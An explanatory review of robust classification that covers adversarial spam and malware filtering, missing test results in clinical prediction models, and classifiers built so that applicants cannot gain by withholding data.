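The adversary in FDROP knows every weight in the filter and deletes the K most harmful words from each message, legitimate or not. A spammer usually has to guess the weights, can add words as well as drop them, and loses sales if the message stops making sense. Worst-case deletion is therefore too pessimistic a model of spam in some ways, but it also leaves out very effective attacks.

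### A sender who pays for every change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), published two years before Globerson and Roweis's deletion game, describes a game in which the spammer has costs instead of a fixed budget. Each change to a message has a cost, such as 1 for every added word, and getting the message delivered is worth a fixed amount, such as 20. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost changes that get the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. The game assumes that legitimate senders don't alter their messages.

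The filter in this game is *naive Bayes*, a linear classifier that weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. Each change to a message has a cost and lowers the message's score by a certain amount, so finding the lowest-cost set of changes that gets it past the filter is a knapsack problem. Such problems are hard in general, but rounding the scores makes this one quick to solve.

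A spammer who stops once the message gets through leaves disguised spam just below the threshold. FDROP's adversary instead deletes as many features as its budget allows. The hinge loss is higher for spam further below the threshold, so FDROP puts extra weight on deletions that such a spammer has no reason to make.

Dalvi and colleagues then work out how a filter should respond. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 spam messages contain a sales pitch, and that one more contains the pitch plus the words "minutes" and "agenda". Two of every 10,000 legitimate messages contain this combination, so an ordinary filter delivers messages that have it. If adding the two words is the easiest way to disguise the pitch, spammers will do so, and 201 of every 10,000 spam messages will contain the combination. A filter designed to account for this should block those messages.

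The idea was tested on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they had not been tampered with.

| What the spammer can do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

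The anticipating filter blocked at most one legitimate message in each test. These results are very good, but the simulated spammer followed exactly the strategy that the filter was built to anticipate. Because the filter is built on the assumption that every spammer who can easily disguise the pitch will do so, it treats a message containing the undisguised pitch as legitimate and delivers it. Dalvi and colleagues note that the filter therefore blocks fewer legitimate messages. But a spammer who disguised nothing would also get through. Worst-case training doesn't have this weakness, because it prepares the classifier for every set of deletions within the budget, including no deletions.

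### Adding innocent words

One of spammers' most common tricks is to pad their messages with innocent words, which a model that only deletes features can't represent. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how well this works. They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and logistic regression, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters had about 290,000 features, with thresholds set so that each blocked 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is high, though some of it reflects users' labelling mistakes.

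The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the sender chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes detection more likely | Makes detection more likely |
| Common English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| Any words that tests on the filter show to be helpful | 59 | 20 |
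| The most helpful words that tests on the filter reveal | 29 | 9 |

The ranges come from using different collections of English text. Random words backfired because spammers had already used them so often that they had become a sign of spam.

Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but it was much easier to evade once a sender could test messages on it. It gave a few innocent words very large negative weights. The largest of these supplied 63% of the score reduction a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for the largest in naive Bayes. With stronger regularisation, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

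This is the same problem of uneven weights as in the deletion examples, but here it concerns words absent from the spam. None of the Spambase experiments described earlier measured it, because their simulated adversaries could not choose which words to add.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, propose a defence against added words. Their filter splits each message into parts and blocks it if any part looks like spam, so innocent words in one part can't make up for a sales pitch in another. They found that it was more robust to added words than standard filters were. The simplest version cuts each message in half, and a spammer could get round it by mixing innocent words into the pitch. Other versions group words by how strongly they suggest spam, wherever they occur. A filter of this kind could also block a legitimate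 message for quoting an advertisement.

### Does it help to keep the weights secret?

A sender who can't see a filter's weights can still learn about them by sending test messages to an account behind the filter. For linear filters whose features are all 0 or 1, Lowd and Meek (2005) prove in *Adversarial Learning* that working out which features can ever affect a decision is NP-complete. But a sender doesn't need to know this to disguise a message. If the sender wants to make as few changes as possible, a fairly simple procedure finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

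On the Hotmail filters, the procedure did better than the theorem guarantees. Its disguises never took more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, and over half were within 17% of the minimum. When the sender could use 23,000 English words, the typical disguise took 23 changes for naive Bayes and 10 for logistic regression. These figures exclude the 16% of attempts on naive Bayes and 28% of those on logistic regression in which the procedure couldn't start.

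Secrecy does make the attacker send more test messages. The typical search took 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for logistic regression. With a list of only 1,000 common words, the numbers fell to 25,000 and 10,000. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

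The assumption that the adversary knows the weights is reasonable for a large mail provider, because anyone can open an account and test its filter. It is too pessimistic for a small organisation with its own filter, unless that filter resembles one the spammer can test elsewhere.

### What the deletion model gets wrong

Legitimate senders don't tamper with their own mail, so FDROP is too pessimistic when it deletes words from legitimate training messages. An engineer could set K to zero for these messages. But the deletions also train the filter not to depend on one or two innocent words to recognise legitimate mail, so any one of these words is less likely to get a very large negative weight. Words with such weights are the ones a spammer would most like to add, so an engineer who stops deleting words from legitimate mail should limit the negative weights in some other way.

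At the extreme, adding words can't fool a filter that has no negative weights, because no word lowers the score. The filters in the four-word example are like this. But if a legitimate message happens to contain several suspicious words, its innocent words can't stop such a filter from blocking it.

The model also treats all words as equally easy to drop, although a spammer can drop "amazing" more easily than the product's name. The importance values of Dekel and colleagues could represent this difference by giving a high value to any word whose deletion would reduce the spammer's sales. For spam filtering, this seems a better basis for the values than how informative each word is.

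A spammer gains nothing when the filter blocks a legitimate message, but the provider may lose a customer. The hinge loss counts this mistake and a missed spam message equally, whereas Dalvi and colleagues weighted it 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily. When the weight rose from 10 to 1,000, the ordinary filter missed 165 untampered spam messages instead of 94. A filter that must rarely block legitimate mail can do less to catch disguised spam.

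Finally, a spammer doesn't need every message to get through. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an estimate that a response rate of 0.001% could bring in $25,000 from a $50 product. That is 500 sales from about 50 million messages. A worst-case guarantee for each message is stricter than necessary, because a provider can make spam unprofitable by blocking enough of it.

### Malware in Android apps

Malware detectors face a similar opponent, but it is clearer which changes that opponent can make. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, studied Drebin, a linear classifier that detects Android malware. Its features record whether an app contains particular items, such as a request for permission to send text messages or a call to a certain system function. The researchers kept the 10,000 most informative features and trained on 30,000 apps.

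As with spam, adding features is generally easier than removing them. An app can request permissions it never uses, but removing a permission that the malicious code needs would stop the code from working. The simulated attacker could therefore add any feature but remove only some.

The robust classifier is a support vector machine with upper and lower limits on its weights. To choose the limits, the researchers simulated attacks on validation data and balanced detection under attack against detection without one. They set the detection threshold so that 1% of harmless apps were flagged as malware. An attacker who knew the weights could cut Drebin's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change fifteen to do the same to the robust classifier. Without an attack, the robust classifier detected only slightly less malware than Drebin.

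The positive and negative weights had separate limits, and tuning produced a tighter limit for the negative ones. Adding harmless-looking features to an app therefore did little to disguise it, and the best attack on the robust classifier mostly removed features. This is useful because removing features is harder than adding them and more likely to break the app. A spam filter could likewise limit the negative weights of innocent words more tightly than the positive weights of suspicious words.

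Attackers who didn't target the classifier achieved much less. The researchers also tested malware that a commercial tool had disguised by renaming and encrypting parts of the code, and every classifier still detected at least 90% of it. The tool leaves the list of permissions and the names of system functions mostly intact, so much of the information that Drebin uses was still visible.

An attacker who changes enough features can give malware almost the same features as harmless apps, and then no choice of weights can separate the two. Demontis and colleagues conclude that engineers need features that are harder to manipulate as well as better weights. Their attacks changed lists of features and didn't produce working apps, so fifteen changes may be harder to make in practice than in the experiment.

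### When the filter moves first

Worst-case training assumes that the adversary gains whatever the filter loses. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argue that this is often too pessimistic, because a spammer wants to make money and doesn't care about the filter's error rate in itself. They use a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. The email provider chooses the filter's weights, and senders then change their messages to suit their own interests.

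The simplest version has an exact solution. Suppose a sender wants a low score but pays ρ/2 times the squared distance by which the message moves, where ρ (rho) sets the price of changes. The sender then minimises

w·x′ + (ρ/2) × (squared distance from x to x′)

where x is the original message and x′ the altered one. The best choice is x′ = x − w/ρ, which changes each feature in proportion to its weight and lowers the score by

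(w₁² + … + w_d²)/ρ

In the four-word example, the sum of squares is 12 for the uneven filter and 9 for the even one. With ρ = 3, the score of the full spam message falls from 3.5 to −0.5 under the uneven filter and to 0.5 under the even one. The worst two deletions happen to give the same scores. However, this sender reduces every word count by a fraction, which isn't possible in a real message.

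The provider can calculate in advance how senders will respond, so it can prepare the filter by requiring a larger margin for spam and a smaller one for legitimate mail during training. In a more realistic version of the model, senders gain little from lowering a score that is already low, so legitimate mail hardly changes. At one setting, the model predicts that senders will add or delete about 16 words per spam message and almost none per legitimate message.

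Brückner and Scheffer tested several methods on four email collections, the longest covering about seven years. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages, then tested it on later mail in chronological order without retraining. The table shows in how many of the 80 periods each method did significantly better or worse than two ordinary methods.

| Method | Against a support vector machine | Against logistic regression |
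|---|---|---|
| Worst-case scaling of word counts | 64 better, 2 worse | 41 better, 3 worse |
| Filter moves first, realistic version | 69 better, 6 worse | 57 better, 5 worse |
| Both sides move at once | 72 better, 0 worse | 72 better, 0 worse |

The first row is the method of Teo and colleagues, which includes deletion as a special case. Preparing for the worst case therefore worked better than not preparing, but assuming a self-interested sender worked better still. In direct comparisons, the realistic version of the Stackelberg game did better than worst-case scaling in 30 periods and worse in 18.

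The method in the last row assumes that neither side sees the other's move. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) also studies this case. This method did about as well as the Stackelberg game, with 14 wins and 16 losses. That isn't surprising, because the messages came from archives. Their senders had been trying to get past other filters and couldn't respond to the ones in the experiment.

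On a collection from an email provider, game-based training also helped most with a few hundred training messages or fewer, and the benefit shrank as the training set grew towards 3,200. A large provider has far more labelled mail than that, so it might gain little accuracy on ordinary later mail, though it would still need protection from senders who test its filter.

### How long does a robust filter last?

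Dekel and colleagues claim only that engineers can wait longer before replacing a robust filter, which gives them more time to respond to new attacks, but the paper doesn't measure this.

Filters trained for an adversary usually did better than ordinary ones on mail from months or years later, which is some evidence that spammers behave like the adversary in the theory. The improvement was smallest in a collection that covered only about three months, which Brückner and Scheffer attribute to the mail hardly changing in that time. The win counts don't show whether the better filters declined more slowly or were better from the start.

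The Android results measure robustness by the number of changed features a classifier withstands, and converting that into time requires assuming how fast attackers work. If they spoil one feature a month, a classifier that withstands fifteen changes lasts over a year and one that withstands two lasts two months. But a spammer who can send 60,000 test messages in a day may find all the useful words at once. In the first study by Lowd and Meek, finding the most helpful words took about 62,000 test messages for naive Bayes and 69,000 for logistic regression, although naive Bayes had more even weights. But the spammer had to add about three times as many words to each message to get past naive Bayes. Their other procedure needed about twice as many test messages for naive Bayes as for logistic regression.

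Even weights therefore reliably make each disguised message more expensive, but they may or may not delay the first successful attack.

### Retraining and repeated contests

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found against added words. In the worst case, logistic regression blocked 99.9% less spam after their attacks. They then retrained both filters on the original 500,000 messages plus 5,000 new ones in which the spam contained added words, and gave the new messages extra weight. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam with added words as they had ordinary spam before the attack.

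This test was easier for the filter than a real contest because the spammer kept using the same list of words after the filter had learned them. Lowd and Meek assume, "and hope", that engineers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words. Jorgensen and colleagues describe similar results from another group, in which mixing spam with legitimate text cut the accuracy of four filters from as much as 98% to between 50% and 75%. Training the filters on equal numbers of normal and disguised messages improved their accuracy on disguised ones.

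When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, they never reached a stable outcome. Spammers added innocent words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then switched to others. Once the first words stopped appearing in spam, they became useful again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, but the anticipating filter did better than the ordinary one in every round.

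Each round's model of the filter was trained only on that round's messages, so it retained nothing about earlier tricks. Lowd and Meek kept the original messages when they retrained. Keeping disguised spam from earlier rounds might stop spammers from reusing old words, but it wouldn't stop them from finding new ones.

Retraining also requires labelled messages, which take time and money to collect. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* describes a group of classifiers that detects when its performance may be declining and retrains itself without new human labels. On spam blogs, the group kept its accuracy with far fewer retrainings than a fixed schedule would have required. Robust training is most useful before retraining, when a new attack has begun but engineers have few examples of it.

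### Spam reworded by language models

Language models make some older attacks more practical. Lowd and Meek considered detecting added words by looking for lists of unrelated words, but pointed out that a spammer could use a language model to turn the list into plausible sentences. This was sophisticated in 2005, but now anyone can do it cheaply.

Rewording also makes deletion easier, because a language model can replace suspicious words while keeping the sales pitch. In the closest older experiment, Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer use synonyms from a dictionary. This attack was the hardest for their anticipating filter, which missed 34% of the spam, compared with 19% when the spammer could only add words. A language model can rewrite whole sentences, so a budget of a few words per message is probably too small for a spammer who uses one.

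Fluent text doesn't necessarily get past a filter, though. Random dictionary words made spam easier to detect, and a general-purpose disguise did little to hide Android malware. A spammer needs to know which wordings work against a particular filter, so the signs in Barracuda's 2025 report that attackers use AI to test wordings are more worrying than its examples of reworded spam.

The email experiments described here used messages from 2010 or earlier and filters that mostly counted words, so their error rates don't carry over to the filters providers use in 2026. Providers can also use evidence outside the message body. The Hotmail filters already used header features, which don't change when a spammer rewords the body.

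## What happens when a diagnostic model meets patients with missing test results?

Gaps in patients' records are seldom random, even though nobody in a hospital is trying to defeat its diagnostic model. The gaps depend on what doctors suspect, what patients can tell them, which tests the laboratory offers and how quickly results reach the computer.

### How a result goes missing

Test results are often missing because nobody ordered the test. *Prediction with Missing Data* gives the example of pulse oximetry, a measure of oxygen in the blood that staff may skip if an accident victim seems stable. Sometimes the patient can't supply the information, as when an unconscious patient can't report a clotting disorder. An insurer may also refuse to pay for a test.

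A patient may have been tested without the result reaching the model. *Diagnosis, testing, treatment, and outcomes*, a study of lung cancer patients in the United States, warns that tumour test results may go unrecorded, especially negative ones. *missForestPredict*, which presents a method for filling in missing values, mentions devices that fail to record or transmit their readings. A contaminated sample results in a missing value if the laboratory notices the contamination and a false value if it doesn't.

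A missing value suggests low risk if staff skipped a test because the patient looked well, as in the earlier lactate example, but high risk if the patient was too ill to answer questions. If the value is missing because a machine broke down, its absence suggests nothing about risk. The record shows the same blank field in all three cases.

### What a test order reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to study how test orders relate to survival. For 233 of 272 types of test, patients who had the test differed in three-year survival from those who didn't, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die. For the other 22, including cholesterol tests, which doctors tend to order at routine check-ups, tested patients were more likely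 to survive.

About a third of the patients had their white blood cells counted, and 92.9% of them were alive three years later. The published figures imply that about 96.1% of the rest were. The time of the test was even more informative. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. For 118 of the 174 tests that improved predictions, the timing was more useful than the result.

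The records date from 2001 to 2006, and each statistical model used only one type of test plus basic facts about the patient. Timing would probably add less to a model that had a full set of results.

Sick patients have more tests, so their records are more complete. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics. Those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A training set limited to complete records will therefore tend to contain too many sick patients.

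Gaps can also point the other way. *Prediction with Missing Data* includes records of 678 people who arrived at a Bordeaux hospital after high-speed accidents, 147 of whom had severe injuries. One feature was whether the patient needed extra oxygen. The published counts give the following risks:

| Needed oxygen | Patients | Severely injured |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 18.0% |
| No | 507 | 17.8% |
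| Not recorded | 121 | 39.7% |

On its own, the recorded value was almost useless, but patients without one had more than twice the risk. If staff had mainly skipped the measurement for stable patients, those patients' risk would have been lower. Perhaps staff were too busy treating the worst injuries to write it down. Whatever the reason, guessing what a missing value meant without looking at the data would have been unsafe.

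### Use the gap or ignore it?

*Prediction with Missing Data* distinguishes two probabilities that a model could estimate. The *missingness-conditional* probability is based on the observed values and which values are missing, while the *missingness-unconditional* probability is based on the observed values only. The two are equal if knowing which values are missing adds no information about the outcome once the observed values are known.

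Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have an infection. A blood test is positive for 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others. Doctors order the test when they suspect an infection, so 90 of the infected patients and 210 of the others get it. The test is positive for 72 of those infected patients and 21 of the others. If all 1,000 patients got the test, it would be positive for 80 infected patients and 90 others.

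| Test result | Risk of infection, using the gaps | Risk of infection, ignoring the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 77% | 47% |
| Negative | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Missing | 1.4% | 10% |

The two columns differ even for patients with a result, because a doctor already suspected that those patients were infected.

Now suppose the hospital starts testing everyone. The next table gives the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better.

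| Hospital's policy | Model that uses the gaps | Model that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Test suspected cases | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| Test everyone | 0.081 | 0.062 |

The model that uses whether a result is missing does better under the old policy but worse under the new one, where its error nearly doubles even though no results are missing. It still assigns a 77% risk to everyone who tests positive, but only 47% of them are now infected.

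The model that uses the gaps is easier to learn. Each patient's record shows which results are missing, so an engineer can estimate these risks from the records, whatever caused the gaps. To learn the model that ignores the gaps, the engineer needs to know what untested patients' results would have been. In the example, the engineer can work this out by assuming that untested infected patients would also have tested positive 80% of the time. That assumption fails if doctors choose to test the infected patients who are most likely to test positive, and the engineer couldn't detect the error from the records.

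*Prediction with Missing Data* recommends weighing the extra accuracy against the risk that testing habits will change, and choosing the target before building the model. Its simulations don't include such a change.

Its Bordeaux results don't settle the question either. Separate models for each pattern of gaps had a Brier score of 0.165 (95% confidence interval 0.147 to 0.183). *Multiple imputation*, which fills each gap with several plausible values and here ignored the pattern, scored 0.228, or 0.299 with missingness indicators added. Giving every patient the average risk of 21.7% would have scored about 0.170. The separate models barely beat that, and the other two did much worse, which is surprising for simple models with four features. The paper takes the success of the separate models as a sign that the gaps carry information, but the other models' poor scores may be due to a fault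 in how the researchers fitted or applied them rather than to ignoring the gaps.

### Filling gaps with data that won't exist in use

Developers can create a mismatch between training and use by filling gaps in the training records with information that doctors won't have. Suppose a model makes its prediction at admission, but a fifth of the training patients had no lactate test that day, so a developer fills in the next day's result. The training records are then complete, and the model learns to rely on lactate. In use, a fifth of patients still have no result at admission, and the next day's doesn't exist yet. The model has also learned from values that partly reflect how the illness developed after admission.

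According to the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), a guide to reporting studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should state how and when they measured each feature. Measurement should happen no later than the moment when doctors would use the model. Researchers should also report the number of missing values in each feature and how they filled them.

Multiple imputation can cause a similar mismatch. During development, statisticians normally use the outcome to help estimate missing values, because leaving it out weakens the apparent link between the feature and the outcome. A new patient's missing values have to be estimated without the outcome, since that is what the model has to predict.

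In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) simulated 600 scenarios with two features, one of them incomplete, to find which methods work together across development, testing and use. For a model that doctors will use only on complete records, multiple imputation that included the outcome usually worked well in development, but it failed when a value's own size affected whether it went missing. For a model that must handle missing values in use, the safest choice was to apply the same imputation method at all three stages.

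Developers don't always follow this rule. Tsvetanova and colleagues give QRISK, which estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, as one example. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits complete records, but in practice the tool replaces missing values with averages. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that such cases ideally need two models, one for complete records and one for incomplete ones.

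They also warn that researchers often test a model with multiple imputation when clinics will fill the gaps with averages, which gives a misleading estimate of its performance. This finding is partly true by definition, because they measured each estimate's error against the result obtained with the clinic's own method. Their other main finding was that predicted risks often matched observed risks less well when developers and clinics filled gaps differently, which is not true by definition.

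### Trained on 197 features, used with 22

Sometimes a hospital never measures most of the features a model was trained on. In *SHIFT*, Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in lung cancer. They trained survival models on 470 patients with data on 197 genetic mutations, then tested them on 102 patients at a US centre that measured only 22 of these mutations.

SHIFT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It processes each feature separately and leaves missing ones out of its calculations, so nobody has to fill them in. During training, *variable-rate masking* also hides a random number of each patient's features, from none to half, and makes a new selection in every pass through the data.

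The table shows the *C-index*, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model predicts a higher risk for the one who died sooner. Guessing scores 0.5. The first column of scores is the average score of five models trained on different parts of the data, and the second is the score of their combined predictions. Cox regression is the standard statistical model of survival, and DeepSurv is a neural network.

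| Method | Average of five models | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT with masking | 0.537 ± 0.03 | 0.570 |
| SHIFT without masking | 0.510 ± 0.04 | 0.555 |
| Cox regression, gaps filled with averages | 0.545 ± 0.01 | 0.570 |
| DeepSurv, gaps filled with averages | 0.558 ± 0.01 | 0.551 |

Masking improved SHIFT's scores, but Yavuz and colleagues acknowledge that SHIFT's combined score only matched that of Cox regression with averages. In the average of five models, both older methods were slightly ahead.

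All these scores are also close to what guessing would produce. The ± figures show only how much the five models varied. Testing on just 102 patients adds a standard error of at least about 0.03, so a score of 0.537 is compatible with guessing and 0.570 is borderline.

The choice of masking rate may also have inflated SHIFT's results. Yavuz and colleagues chose a maximum of 50% after comparing results that included the test patients. With maximums of 75% and 100%, the combined scores were 0.542 and 0.536, both lower than without masking. A maximum of 50% worked best even though it hides at most 98 features and the US patients lacked 175. Masking also raised the combined scores for two groups of brain cancer patients with no missing features, so some of its benefit may come from reducing overfitting.

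Training only on the 22 shared mutations gave a combined score of at most 0.528. Adding the US patients to the training set, even with their missing test results, raised SHIFT's combined score on another 101 patients from 0.602 to 0.629. Both results suggest that discarding features or incomplete records hurts performance, but the groups are too small to be sure.

### A year of live data in Michigan

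Few studies compare a model's live inputs with the tidier data that researchers use. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) does so for a model that predicts hospital bowel infections caused by the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The team trained the model on records from the University of Michigan's research database, which received data one day to one week after staff entered them. The live system needed data within eight hours, so the team built a separate, faster feed. The model then ran for nearly a year without showing its predictions to staff.

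| Patients | Source of data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 |

The last two rows cover the same patients, so the difference of 0.016 comes from the data feed rather than from changes in patients or treatment. This difference is within the margin of error. Of the model's 8,070 features, 77% differed between the two sources at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days.

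Most of the differences did little harm. The most damaging ones were in patients' medication histories, where the values were present but didn't mean quite the same thing as in training. The live system had to piece these histories together from two sources, and it identified earlier hospital stays by codes that can change later. In the first half of the study, replacing the live medication histories with those from the research database raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787.

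The average also hides some large errors. The system failed to run on 10 of 356 days, partly because of a fault in the admissions data feed. For 46 hospital stays, the highest predicted risk differed by more than 0.5 between the two sources, and in 41 of these the live system had missed many days of the stay. A hospital should therefore monitor both whether its data are arriving and how accurate the model is on average.

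### Does worst-case deletion suit a clinic?

In the hypothetical hospital, an adversary allowed to delete one result per patient would hide positive results from infected patients and negative results from everyone else. All the remaining results would be wrong. The best defence is to ignore the test and give every patient a 10% risk, which yields a Brier score of 0.090. This is worse than all four scores in the earlier table, including the score that the model relying on missing results received after the hospital changed its policy.

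The drawback is so large because the example has only one test. With several overlapping tests it is smaller but doesn't disappear, as in the earlier diagnosis from four results. Doctors in the example also obtain results for 90 of the 100 infected patients, which is almost the opposite of what an adversary would do.

Worst-case training is therefore a poor default for a diagnostic model, but the worst-case calculation is still a useful check. Engineers can delete each result in turn from complete records to find the tests a diagnosis depends on most, and the hospital can make sure those results arrive. This matters because missing results were more common among the most severely injured patients in the Bordeaux records.

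### What a clinic can do instead

One option is to train a separate model for each set of available results. This uses the information in which results are missing, but rare patterns leave too little data to train on. In Bordeaux, four patterns covered 94% of patients. For a group of 15 patients who lacked two features, the separate model predicted less accurately than multiple imputation, with a Brier score of 0.343 compared with 0.236. A clinic could use separate models for the common patterns and fill in values for the rest. In *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024) calculate the weights of the smaller models by correcting those of the original, to make separate models easier to install in health record systems.

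Filling in missing values is harder at the bedside than in research because it has to work for a single new patient, as Hoogland, Barreveld and colleagues point out in *Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model*. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2020) note in *Real-time handling of Missing Predictor Values* that existing methods often need immediate access to data from similar patients. Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend either separate models or *regression imputation*, which estimates each missing value from the patient's other results with a fixed equation that developers can publish with the model.

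*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* likewise favours estimating missing values from the patient's other data over using overall averages. It describes a model that ran while the patient was under anaesthetic and calculated the risk of nausea after surgery. The doctor could no longer ask the patient for missing information, so the software had to estimate it.

A model can also withhold a prediction, as PREDICT v3 does when certain features are missing. This avoids misleading numbers but leaves some patients without an estimate. In Bordeaux, a model that required all four features would have excluded 37.5% of patients.

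The remaining option is to order the missing test, if there is time and the result could change the decision. The model that ignores gaps can make the test look more useful than it is. Suppose doctors in the hypothetical hospital give antibiotics when the risk of infection is above 20%. That model gives an untested patient a 10% risk, which a positive result would raise to 47%. But the doctors had reasons for not testing these patients, and only 10 of the 700 are infected. If all 700 were tested, about 8 infected patients and 69 others would test positive, so a positive result would mean a risk of only about 10%, too low for antibiotics.

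Suppose the software prompts the test anyway and the result is positive. The model that uses gaps would estimate the patient's risk at 77%, because doctors had tested only the patients they suspected of having the disease in its training data. The model that ignores gaps would estimate 47%, which is also far too high. A hospital whose software can prompt tests should record whether a doctor or the software asked for each one, so that engineers can account for the difference when they retrain the model.

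## What if the person being classified chooses what to withhold?

A student may leave a bad test score off a college application, and a loan applicant may leave out part of an unflattering credit record. Both withhold information that could hurt their chances because they want a favourable decision, not because they want the classifier to fail.

People who choose what to withhold are milder opponents than the adversary in worst-case training. FDROP's adversary deletes the strongest evidence for the right answer, so it would remove a good student's best scores. A real student who deserves a place hides only what might prevent admission, and if the student is then admitted, the decision is correct. Hiding causes errors only when it gets undeserving applicants accepted.

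If every applicant had every value, the college could prevent withholding by rejecting all incomplete applications. It can't do this when some values are missing for innocent reasons. Many US students, for example, take only one of the two main admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and a college can't distinguish them from students who took both and reported only the better result. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) set out to solve this problem in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*.

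### An example with two admission tests

In their example, each test result is either high or low, and every applicant has taken at least one test. There are eight equally common kinds of applicant.

| SAT | ACT | Share who deserve admission | Best rule if nobody hides scores | Best rule if applicants hide scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 90% | Admit | Admit |
| High | Low | 70% | Admit | Admit |
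| High | Not taken | 60% | Admit | Admit |
| Not taken | High | 60% | Admit | Reject |
| Low | High | 30% | Reject | Reject |
| Low | Not taken | 20% | Reject | Reject |
| Not taken | Low | 20% | Reject | Reject |
| Low | Low | 10% | Reject | Reject |

If everyone reports every score, the first rule is wrong for 25% of applicants. But students with a low SAT score and a high ACT score can get in by hiding the SAT score, which raises the error rate to 30%. The second rule is wrong for 27.5% of applicants. It admits exactly the students with a high SAT score, so the college doesn't need the ACT score.

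The two tests end up with different roles because hiding a low ACT score does no harm. Most students with a high SAT and a low ACT score deserve admission anyway.

### Why truthful classifiers are enough

A classifier is *truthful* if hiding a feature never turns a rejection into an acceptance. Of the first two rules in the table, only the second is truthful.

An engineer can consider only truthful classifiers, which give applicants no reason to hide anything, without losing any accuracy. Any classifier can be turned into a truthful one that gives each applicant the best decision they could have got from the original by choosing what to withhold. Every applicant then gets the same decision as before without hiding anything. For example, the first rule in the table becomes a truthful rule that admits students who report a low SAT score and a high ACT score, and its error rate is still 30%.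 Economists call this the *revelation principle*.

The new classifier is truthful because someone who hides one value and then another could have hidden both at once. Hiding a value therefore never gives applicants an option they didn't have with the full record. This argument can fail if each person may hide only a limited amount. If applicants could hide only one score each, a student with three scores couldn't pass for someone with one, but a student with two could. The best rule might then depend on some students hiding a score.

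### A minimum cut

The first of Krishnaswamy and colleagues' three methods finds the best truthful classifier when the engineer knows how common each kind of applicant is. It represents the problem as a network with a start, an end and one point for every possible report, then finds a *minimum cut*, the set of links with the smallest total weight that can be removed to leave no path from start to end. Standard algorithms do this efficiently.

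Each report has a link from the start, which the algorithm cuts if the classifier accepts the report. The link's weight is the share of all applicants who have that record and don't deserve acceptance. Each report also has a link to the end, which the algorithm cuts if the classifier rejects the report. That link's weight is the share who have that record and do deserve acceptance. The total weight of the cut links is therefore the error rate. A link of infinite weight runs from each record to every report that hiding could produce from it, which prevents the algorithm from rejecting the full record while accepting the reduced one.

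In the admissions example, the only conflict is between students who have a low SAT score and a high ACT score and students who have only a high ACT score. Admitting both groups adds 5 percentage points to the 25% error rate, and rejecting both adds 2.5, so the minimum cut rejects both.

This method can overfit badly when the training set is limited. If the features can take any numerical value, almost every new report is absent from the training set, and the algorithm rejects such reports by default. Sorting the values into a few bins, such as "high" and "low", reduces this problem.

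### The most favourable of several classifiers

The second method, called *hill-climbing*, trains several classifiers, each on a different subset of the features. Each classifier rejects any application that lacks a feature it needs, and the applicant gets in if at least one classifier accepts. Hiding a value can't help the applicant, because it only rules out some of the classifiers. Krishnaswamy and colleagues also prove the converse, that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a collection of this kind.

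Training improves the classifiers one at a time, fitting each to the examples that all the others reject, because an example that any other classifier accepts is accepted whatever this one decides. If each fit is the best possible, the number of training errors never rises, so the process must stop. On an Australian credit dataset, training took between two and five rounds on average.

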